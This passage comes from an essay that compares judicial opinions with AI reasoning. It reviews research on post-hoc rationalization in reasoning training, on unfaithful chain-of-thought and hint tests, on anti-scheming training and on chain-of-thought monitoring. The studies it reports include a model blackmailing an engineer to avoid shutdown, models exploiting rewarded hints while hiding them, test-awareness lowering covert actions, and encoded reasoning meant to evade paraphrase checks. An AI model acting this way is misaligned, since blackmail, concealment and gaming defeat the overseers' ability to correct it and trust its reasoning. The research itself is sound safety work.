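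Oral argument raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but barely raised it for Thomas and Alito. For those two, the model must have relied mainly on the type of case and their past votes. Predictions made this way can fail when a justice's legal views conflict with their usual sympathies. In *Thompson v. United States*, the model predicted that both would vote to uphold a conviction for making false statements, probably because they rarely side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse, and Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the exact words of the statute, which covered "false" but not "misleading" statements, may have mattered more. Their stated procedure may have been a better guide here than their records.

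Chief Justice Roberts once studied 28 cases and found that the side the justices asked more questions lost 86% of the time. A lawyer can fairly use this in a forecast, because the questions come before the vote. But a hostile question usually means that the justice already leans against that side. If a sore throat had kept the justice silent, the vote would probably have been the same. The questions therefore predict the vote but mostly aren't part of how the justice decides, and a model that relies on them may learn little about why the justice leans that way.

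### Forecasts with opinions attached

A developer could combine the two kinds of model, using one to predict how a justice will vote and the other to write an opinion for that result in the justice's style. Even if the predicted votes were usually right and nobody could tell the opinions from real ones, the combination would not explain the decisions. The first model might predict a vote from the justice's questions, and the second might then write ten pages about the wording of the statute. Changing the statute might change the opinion without changing the prediction.

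Stiglitz argues that a legal system needs "not just dispositions, forecasted or realized, but also explanations." Explanations guide other courts and give later lawyers specific reasoning to argue against. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American public schools, even Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, doubted that the Court had a majority for overruling its old precedent. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Such a forecast gives a lawyer a reason to settle, but it doesn't give her a written justification for the old rule that she could attack.

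That argument holds even if judges' published reasons are often rationalizations. In the combined system, every opinion would be a rationalization, because the model that writes it receives the result first.

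## Fine-tuning on reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers who want to train a model to reason often have questions and correct answers but no written reasoning to connect them. They can give a model each question with its answer and have it write the reasoning, much as a law clerk writes an opinion after the panel has voted. Experiments with such training text are the closest controlled test of what a model learns from reasons written after the decision.

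The best-known early method is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. A model attempts each question by writing its reasoning and then an answer, and the developer keeps the attempts that end correctly. When the model fails, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The developer then removes the hints, fine-tunes the model on all the successful reasoning as though the model had produced it unaided, and repeats the process. The hints let the model learn from questions it couldn't solve. But the method checks only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't filter out reasoning that works backward from the answer.

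### What the student never sees

Suppose the task is to factor 7,429. A writer who knows the answer can write, "Dividing by 17 gives 437, and 437 is 19 × 23." Both steps are correct, but they leave out the search. Someone who didn't know the answer would probably have tried 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 first. A student who imitates this solution will learn to state that 17 works without learning how to find it.

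Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe this as a mismatch between training and use. The training text comes from P(R | Q, A), the distribution of reasoning R given the question Q and the answer A, but the student later has to write from P(R | Q) because it isn't given the answer.

Selecting reasoning by its answer doesn't have to cause this problem. A developer could have a model reason many times without the answer and keep only the attempts that reach it, as in the first half of STaR. By Bayes' rule, the attempts that survive follow the distribution

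P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

This favors reasoning that succeeds, but the writer still had to find the answer every time. A writer who sees the answer from the start can skip the search, or bring up a fact only because the answer contains it.

Peng and colleagues measure the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

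Σ idf(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × n_A(w).

Here n_R(w) and n_A(w) count how often the word w appears in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. The sums cover the answer's content words, except those that appear in the question.

*Trajectory anchoring* compares a model's uncertainty about each next word of the reasoning without the answer and with it:

(1/T) Σ [H(next word | Q, R so far) − H(next word | Q, A, R so far)].

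T is the length of the reasoning, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in the worked example. In the solution above, "17" is hard to predict without the answer and easy with it, while "437" is easy either way because it follows from the division. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues calculated the difference at only five points in each text.

*Probabilistic anchoring* is how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the model has read C. The score is

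[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q),

and negative values count as 0. If the answer costs 2 bits per token after the question alone and 1.5 bits after the reasoning as well, the score is 0.25. The invented court's opinions would score nearly 1, because they remove almost all doubt about the decision. An honest proof would also score high, though, so this measure can't show by itself that the writer worked backward.

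### Telling the writer to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 questions from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had a strong model, Qwen3-Max, prepare a polished answer to each. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then wrote the reasoning with both the question and the answer in view. One prompt didn't restrict the reasoning. Another told the model not to reveal the answer or hint at it, and a harsher version threatened it with punishment by an "Almighty Ruler". The researchers scaled the trajectory and probabilistic scores in the table so that reasoning written without the answer would score about 0 and the middle of the four methods about 50. They averaged the lexical scores differently, so those reference points don't apply to the lexical column.

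| Instructions to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning, but the answer's influence on the choice of each next word grew. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so must keep checking whether they are. They haven't tested whether anything similar happens inside the model. The increase may be fragile. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and an apparent increase on an earlier version of the measure largely disappeared when the researchers reran it with a better baseline.

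Writing as though the answer were unknown doesn't seem to solve the problem. If a court told its clerks to write as though the vote had not happened, the opinions might sound more open-minded but depend on the vote just as much.

Peng and colleagues propose a method in which the writer first makes an outline, or "skeleton". Each line has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of the step without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The writer then expands the outline into full reasoning. It can see the answer at both stages, but with the outline to follow, all three scores fell. The share of texts that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38% to 55%.

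Peng and colleagues also calculate a limit on how much the outline can reveal. A choice among eight labels carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the labels in an outline of n steps carry at most 3n bits about the answer. The descriptions can reveal more, and the outline's length adds a little. The 30 bits from the labels in a ten-step outline are very little compared with an answer several paragraphs long, but more than enough to give away the result of an appeal, because "affirm" or "reverse" is a single bit. In the invented court, the outline line "explain why the earlier case was different" would give away the decision to anyone who knew which result precedent favored. The method may therefore work much less well for legal opinions than for long answers.

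### What happened to the students

For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write reasoning for 100,000 LMArena questions with the answers in view, then fine-tuned smaller models on that reasoning. In the best variant, they first fine-tuned the large model to write good outlines. They tested the smaller models on AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage correct.

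| Reasoning in the further training | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.0 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Ordinary answer-visible | 33.3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Writer told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Outline first | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 |

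Training on ordinary reasoning written with the answer in view cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score by more than half. Peng and colleagues think the model learns a "linear, confident, non-exploratory" style from such reasoning, which fails when it doesn't already know the answer.

They describe the decline on open-ended tasks as more gradual, since a judge can accept many different responses. But they give no scores for the untrained models on those tasks, so their results don't show how much performance fell, if at all. The gap between the trained models was similar on both kinds of task. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-visible reasoning and 59.5 after training on the best variant. That gap is about nine points, compared with eleven on AIME. On a test of long conversations, the instructions to hide the answer lowered Qwen3-8B's score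 from 38.2 to 35.5 with the milder version and 33.0 with the threat.

### The visible answer or the missing mathematics

The fall from 70.0 to 33.3 has several possible causes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the training questions included no competition-level mathematics, and a model trained for a long time on everyday questions may lose skills it isn't using. Training another copy on the same questions, with reasoning whose writer couldn't see the answers, would test this, but the AIME results include no such copy. Even the best variant recovered only 11 of the 37 points lost.

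The comparison between ordinary and outline-first reasoning is cleaner, because the same large model wrote both for the same questions and answers. Outlining raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score by about seven points, which is two problems out of 30, and left Qwen3-32B's unchanged. So the direct evidence that the answer's influence damages mathematical ability is much weaker than the fall to 33.3 suggests.

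Which model writes the reasoning may also matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on responses that expressed a particular attitude, such as concern for animals. The small model's GPQA score was lower when GPT-4.1 had rewritten the reasons in those responses than when the small model had rewritten them itself. Rewriting by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger outside model, also lowered the score, but rewriting by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the small model's own. The students in the table also learned from another Qwen model, so the choice of writer probably explains less of their loss.

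Peng and colleagues came closest to a direct test in a smaller experiment with 16,000 questions. They compared reasoning written with the answer in view to ordinary reasoning by a strong model that couldn't see the answer, and scored the results on ArenaHard.

| Reasoning in the training text | Qwen3-Max as teacher | Kimi 2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Writer could not see the answer | 45.2 | 37.8 |
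| Ordinary answer-visible | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Outline first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Here the visible answer seems to have lowered scores by only one or two points, and a better way of writing with the answer in view raised them by more than that. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model that reasons without the answer may also reach a different one. To separate the causes, a researcher would have one model write reasoning for mathematical and everyday questions, with and without the answers, and keep only the unaided attempts that reached the same answers.

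### When reasons help

Many judicial opinions announce the result first and defend it afterward. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told language models to do the same, stating the final answer immediately and then justifying it. The justification can't have led to the answer, because the model wrote the answer first. Still, in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test, the answers were more accurate than when the models gave an answer alone. Having to justify the answer seems to have changed how the models computed it. Models told to summarize afterward, or to state a level of confidence, were less accurate than models told to justify their answers.

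Sin and colleagues then fine-tuned ten open models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. The training penalty was

−Σ log P(next word of the justification | question, answer, justification so far),

so nothing in it directly rewarded the models for getting the answer right. The accuracy of their immediate answers nevertheless improved in 91% of settings, including on tests of science and general knowledge. Mistral-Small, for instance, went from 37.8% to 45.2% on GPQA. It did best with justifications it had written itself, and reached only 36.4% with those of a stronger model, which fits what de la Fuente and Conmy found about outside writers.

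So a model can get better at reaching answers by learning to justify answers it was given. This is encouraging for training on opinions, but mathematics is a favorable case. Only the correct answer to a problem has a sound proof, so learning to justify answers is partly learning what makes them correct. When a respectable judge could decide an appeal either way, both results have a good justification, and the same training might not favor either. Sin and colleagues also compared their models mainly with models that did no reasoning, so their results don't show that reasons written after an answer are as useful as reasons written before it.

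Training on reasoning can also lower accuracy when the writer never saw the answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 reason through questions from 18 tasks and kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a small open model from 2023, either on the reasoning and answers or on the answers alone. Including the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the harder tasks tended to benefit most. So if accuracy falls after training on reasoning written with the answer in view, the fall alone doesn't show that seeing the answer caused it.

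The reasons people give for their own verdicts can be useful too. A reward model is a model that scores other models' responses during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained reward models that list their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. They divided human annotators' written reasons into separate points, then used

reward = match with the human points × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

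A correct verdict reached for entirely wrong reasons received no credit. Reward models trained this way beat those trained on verdicts alone by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

One of their examples suggests why. OpenAI's o3-mini compared two sets of advertisements and chose the same one as the human expert. But it praised the winning set's emoji and missed that the other set left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. A model that learns only from verdicts cannot tell which of those differences mattered.

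This supports training on published reasons, since annotators, like judges, explain their own decisions. But anyone can check whether an advertisement is too long, and annotators have little motive to leave out what influenced them. The benefit may be smaller when the writers don't know, or won't say, what influenced their decisions.

### Reasoning with the rules in view

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, but not the answer. It reasons about how the rules apply before responding. A second model that also has the rules scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning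 rewards the model for responses that comply.

The training text comes from P(R, A | Q, rules), while the finished model has to work from P(R, A | Q). This is also a mismatch, but a much easier one to overcome. The same rules apply to many requests, so the model can store them in its parameters, which it can't do with the answer to a question it has never seen.

The legal equivalent would be a clerk who reads the statute and precedents and drafts an opinion before anyone votes. The filter still selects drafts by result, but the clerk didn't write them to reach a predetermined one. A model trained on them would learn the stated procedure, as the developer intends.

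In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research used the method to train models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this belief rather than from the rules the models were taught.

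### Approved behavior with and without its reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on approved behavior alone with training on behavior and fuller reasons for it. The model studied, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes misbehaved in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

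The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction to think carefully about an AI's role and to be honest and open. They removed this instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it discussed its values and obligations at greater length in the new set. Training on the new set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

A set of 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice did as well as 85 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant faced the dilemma itself. The smaller set brought misconduct down to about 1%. To make it, Claude drafted each response, reviewed it alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (a document that describes how Claude should behave), and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19%.

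The reasons in all these examples resemble published justifications because they are explanations addressed to a user, not private reasoning before an answer. The model that wrote the final version of the advice was given both the rules and a finished draft. Reasons written after an answer exists can evidently improve how a model behaves. But Claude could change the advice as it rewrote it, while a clerk who writes up a panel's vote usually has to keep the result.

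The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because both of the first two sets contained some reasoning and the better one may have been better in other ways. In a simpler test of a trivial habit, De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, then gave it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When the training solutions also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But adding an irrelevant sentence instead, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the figure to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. Part of the benefit of stating a reason may therefore not depend on its content.

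The content of the reasoning does seem to matter for less trivial habits. In another experiment by the same researchers, one model was trained on advice about subjects such as food and pest control that gave the animals' welfare as a reason. A second model was trained on the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons instead. On new questions, the first model showed more concern for animals.

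If judicial opinions work the same way, the stated reason could determine what a model learns from a decision and applies to new cases. A model that read about the invented court's reversals might learn something about precedent from each one, even though the judges acted out of sympathy. This would help explain why GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than human judges did, though Posner and Saran's experiments can't confirm it.

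Examples of behavior, like decisions without opinions, also leave unclear which rule they follow. To address this, Anthropic has proposed "model spec midtraining", which trains a model on documents about its rules and the reasons for them before training it on examples. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on similar documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Such documents may also make the improvement last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two models on unrelated examples after both had learned to behave better in similar dilemmas. The model that had learned from examples alone lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one that had first trained on the documents lost up to 39%. They ran this only once for each model.

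### From mathematics to judgment

None of these experiments used legal opinions. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the mathematics experiments because it involves a judgment on which people often disagree. Lee and colleagues trained models to decide whether an image would persuade viewers of a message such as "Make coffee at home". Four people had rated each image, and the researchers kept only the images on which at least three-quarters of the votes agreed. They then gave the verdicts to larger models, which wrote reasons for them, and trained the smaller models on both the verdicts and the reasons.

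The four smaller models had similar accuracy whether they were trained with reasons (72.5% to 75.7%) or on verdicts alone (72.1% to 74.6%). The models trained with reasons also gave reasons that supported their decisions more consistently than untrained models did. But when Lee and colleagues edited the images to weaken the evidence a model had cited, the trained models lost confidence in their decisions less often than the untrained ones, and for one of the four the difference was large. Training on answer-visible reasons therefore made the models' explanations look better, but the evidence in them had somewhat less effect on what the models decided.

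Answer-visible training could be either more or less harmful for judgment than for mathematics. A bad approach to a competition problem usually produces a wrong number, so a developer can discard it by checking the answer. Checking the outcome of an opinion would discard very little, because a competent writer can argue for either result in a contested case. On the other hand, a model that can no longer search for a solution will fail most competition problems, since it has little chance of guessing the answer. In an appeal with two possible results, guessing would be right about half the time, so the damage would be much harder to notice.

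The reasons in Anthropic's examples were also the ones its developers wanted the model to act on. Judges may leave out what led to their decisions, and none of these experiments trained a model on decisions whose stated reasons concealed a known cause. Even when the stated reasons are the real ones, an opinion usually omits the arguments its author tried and abandoned, just as the solution for 7,429 omits the failed divisions. A model that learns only from opinions may therefore learn the court's arguments but also learn to be more certain than the judges were, as Liu's experiment with Chinese judges suggests.

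## Tests of whether a model's stated reasoning produces its answer

A model trained on reasons written after the decision might write reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches its own answers. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to tell, so researchers may add a hint to the prompt, or edit or delete the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes.

### A bias that one explanation in 426 mentioned

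The best-known early test is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since replaced, multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of reasoning problems and had the models reason before answering. They then biased the prompts. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt began with solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

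Spamann and Klöhn had used the same design on federal judges, whose reasons also left out what had changed their votes.

Another experiment by Turpin and colleagues is even closer to judging. They gave models a description of two people and weak evidence pointing to one of them, and asked which person had done something. The models often relied on the evidence when it pointed to the person a stereotype would suggest, but treated it as inconclusive when it pointed to the other person. Either response is reasonable on its own, so the bias shows only when someone compares the two. The judges in the war crimes appeal may have done something similar when they followed the unfavorable precedent more often against Vuković than against Horvat.

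GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 typically wrote a few sentences of reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The reasoning has to help these models reach their answers, so one might expect it to show more accurately how they reached them.

### How often reasoning models admit to using a hint

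In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a professor's opinion or a visual pattern marking the right option in the examples. Others were hints a model ought to report, such as grading code that revealed the expected answer or an answer key that someone had obtained without permission.

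The researchers looked only at questions where the model changed its answer to the hinted one, and counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. They also corrected for changes that happened by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 5. About 5 of the 20 switches would probably have happened without the hint, so not mentioning the hint in those cases shouldn't count against the model.

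When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. When the hint was an unauthorized answer key, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%. So the reasoning was more informative than in 2023, but it still usually omitted a factor that had changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers. At first, the model acknowledged hints more often, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rates then leveled off at 28% and 20% despite further training.

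In another experiment, the prompts contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the training program rewarded that answer. The model learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often argued that the wrong answer was correct. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, so the training gave the model no reason to report the hint.

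The exact percentages depend on the wording of the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reused the six kinds of hint but made several blunter. It described the professor as a Stanford expert, explained the grading program in plain English, and told the model outright to use the leaked information. According to the paper, such wording may make models both follow and mention the hints more often. A figure like 25% is therefore best read as a result for one set of hints rather than a general rate of honesty.

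### Reasoning that leaves out the hint but still leads to the answer

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make a model think of something it would otherwise have missed. If the model writes that consideration down and follows it to the answer, the written steps did produce the answer, and the account omits only what prompted them. Newell and Shanks made a similar point about the shoppers who chose the last pair of stockings.

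For some purposes, what an explanation leaves out matters more than whether its stated reasons had an effect. A defendant who lost because of his nationality gains little from learning that the argument against him did persuade the judge. But whether the stated reasoning influenced the answer affects where to look for the problem. A hint could cause one glaring error that the model would reject if it had never seen the hint, or it could slightly bias many sentences. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by stopping the model at different points in its reasoning and having it continue many times from each. Unmentioned hints mostly worked gradually, through the reasoning, and the effect persisted when the hint was removed and the model continued from a partly written chain of thought. In that case no single sentence contains the bias, and a careful reader may find nothing wrong with any of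 them.

The invented court's bias worked in the same way, through the choice of arguments. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in models with no hint at all. They measured the probability that three small open models gave each option before reasoning, and treated these probabilities as the model's prior belief, B. The probability of the reasoning R and the answer A is then

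P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B),

so the belief can affect either what the model writes or how it uses what it has written. In their most detailed analysis, of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, both happened. But when the model started out confidently wrong, most of the errors came from the writing. It wrote reasoning that supported the wrong option and then followed it. When its prior belief was strong, it also wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options, and more often ended where it had begun.

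A more direct way to separate the two routes is to change the hint in one place at a time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right 75% of the time. A model could therefore score about 75% by copying the suggestion and doing no arithmetic. The researchers altered the suggested number either in the prompt or in the model's written reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. Their score is

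(shift from editing the reasoning − shift from editing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts).

If editing the reasoning changes the answer three times as much as editing the prompt does, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the answer depends more on the prompt, regardless of what is written in the reasoning. The paper also tested several changes to the training method and found that they made the answers depend more on the reasoning, and didn't just add mentions of the hint.

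To test a model that decides appeals, a tester could take the reasoning the model wrote when it reversed a sympathetic defendant's conviction, place that reasoning after the file of an unsympathetic defendant whose conviction the model had affirmed, and have the model finish with a decision. If the model now reverses, sympathy affects its decisions through the arguments it chooses. If it still affirms, it is responding to the file directly, and the argument does not determine the decision.

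### The Necessity measure

All the tests so far need someone to think of a hint. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no hint. It measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer if it skipped the reasoning. (This is Manqing Liu, not the Liu who ran the experiments on Chinese judges.)

Let p be the probability of the model's answer after it has written its reasoning, and q the probability of that same answer when the prompt tells it not to reason. Then

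Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

Necessity is the penalty without reasoning minus the penalty with reasoning, divided by their sum, where the penalty is −log p, as in training. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with reasoning and 0.2 without. In bits, the penalties are 0.15 and 2.32, so Necessity is (2.32 − 0.15) / (2.32 + 0.15), or 0.88. If the probability without reasoning is 0.85, that penalty is only 0.23 bits, and Necessity falls to (0.23 − 0.15) / (0.23 + 0.15), or 0.21. A score near 1 means the model would have been very unlikely to reach the answer without reasoning, and a score near 0 means the reasoning made little difference. The score is negative if the reasoning made the answer less likely.

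Because the formula compares the penalties as a ratio, it can give odd results for very confident models:

| Probability with reasoning | Probability without reasoning | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

In the third row, the reasoning raised the probability by less than one percentage point, but the score is almost as high as in the first. In the fourth row, the reasoning raised the probability by 40 points, but the score is much lower. Anyone using the measure should therefore also look at the two probabilities.

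To check that Necessity detects what it should, Liu and colleagues needed a model whose answers they knew did not depend on its reasoning. They started with OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle: counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island on a grid. These puzzles are hard to solve without writing out the steps. Qwen3-4B, another small model, solved 15 to 18% of them without reasoning and over 90% with it.

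They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo on 5,000 examples of each puzzle with ordinary prompts. Another copy, which they call the post-hoc model, got prompts that stated the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning" to support it. Both copies learned from the same verified reasoning. Unlike in the training described in the previous section, the writer of this reasoning had not seen the answer, which was given only in the post-hoc model's prompts.

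The post-hoc model's Necessity fell during training, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. But when they tested the model without reasoning, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so the model could simply copy it. This shows that Necessity can detect reasoning that an answer doesn't depend on. But the result is poor evidence about what the model would do with an ordinary question, and so about whether training on justifications teaches a model to decide first and explain later. The training may have made the model rely more heavily on an answer it was shown, but that would have no effect when the prompt contained no answer.

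To test for a lasting habit, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers but with different reasoning. One copy would get reasoning by a writer who saw the answers, and the other would get reasoning by a writer who didn't. Both copies would then get new questions with no answer in the prompt. The model must sometimes be able to answer these questions without reasoning, because otherwise it couldn't decide on an answer in advance. Lower Necessity in the copy trained on reasoning by the writer who saw the answers would suggest that it had learned to rationalize.

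Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained to reason at length may do badly without reasoning partly because the situation is unfamiliar. Its q would then be too low and its Necessity too high.

### What a high score leaves open

Every word a model writes gives it another round of computation, so writing out reasoning might affect its answer even if the content of the reasoning doesn't. Liu and colleagues test for this with a measure called Substantivity, which uses the same formula as Necessity but replaces the reasoning with an equally long passage about an unrelated problem. If the model still gives its answer with about the same probability, the answer didn't depend on what the reasoning said. The Chinese judges who only waited a minute before sentencing served a similar purpose.

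A model's choice of words might also carry hidden information. To check, Liu and colleagues have another model paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the answer becomes less likely. They trained a copy of OLMo to write its reasoning in a code that used, for example, "ko" for 0 and "pa" for 1. The paraphrase test detected the code, although more clearly early in training than later.

A model could pass all three tests and still not report what influenced it. Suppose the perfect imitator of the invented court would affirm an unsympathetic defendant's conviction 75% of the time without writing any reasons, as the court does, and 99% of the time after writing an argument for affirming. Its Necessity is 0.93. The argument's content also affects the decision, and a paraphrase would lead to the same decision. But only changing the defendant would reveal that sympathy had affected which argument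 the model wrote.

Necessity tests whether a model's decision depends on its stated reasons, while the hint test checks whether the decision depends on something those reasons leave out. Both could be true of a model that has learned a court's actual procedure along with its way of writing.

### Problems that a model cannot solve in its head

A common reply to the findings about hints is that following a hint takes no work, so the model has no need to write about it. On a problem too long for the model to solve without writing, the steps that produce the answer have to go through the text, where someone can read them. Liu and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR and the OpenAI and Apollo Research study of anti-scheming training for the view that written reasoning may be a reliable record only on tasks the model can't do without it.

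A model does a limited amount of computation for each word. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' internal states early in their reasoning and found signs that, on simple tasks, these states already contained a rough version of what was coming. The written steps remained crucial on tasks that combine several steps.

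Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, provide evidence on a larger scale. They had a second model, the monitor, read a model's output and judge whether some property was present, such as a hint having changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. When a small model reasoning at length could perform as well as a large one reasoning briefly, the small one was often easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

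This fits the reply well, since the small model presumably had to write down steps that the large one could skip. But it tests the reply only indirectly, because Guan and colleagues varied how long the models reasoned, not whether they needed to reason. Longer reasoning also gives a monitor more chances to find an incidental clue. The monitor succeeds if it can infer the hint's influence from any clue, so a model can be easy to monitor even if it never states that it used the hint.

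The reply is also less reassuring for legal decisions than for mathematics. Wan and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised the three models' accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on algebra problems, but by only 5 on one set of commonsense questions, where one of the models did slightly worse. A model needs its reasoning less when it can choose a plausible answer immediately, which is easy in an appeal with two possible outcomes. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal without an explanation, its decisions were much the same.

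Parts of a legal decision take several steps, such as working out where each party lived on the date of the accident and which state's law applies as a result. GPT-4o's explanations in the car accident case often showed the wrong date, so a reader could find the mistake. But a model needs no chain of steps to lean toward a defendant with a sick child. The influences that judges most often leave out, such as sympathy, are therefore also the ones a model could most easily act on without writing them down.

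Even on questions of attitude, asking for reasons first seems to change some answers. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three open models play survey respondents with opinions on affordable housing near their homes. The models' answers after a brief explanation differed from their answers without one in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these differences are noise, because each answer came from a separate run with some randomness. Subtracting the rate at which two runs without explanations disagree would give the share that the explanations caused.

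### Harder problems without visible reasoning

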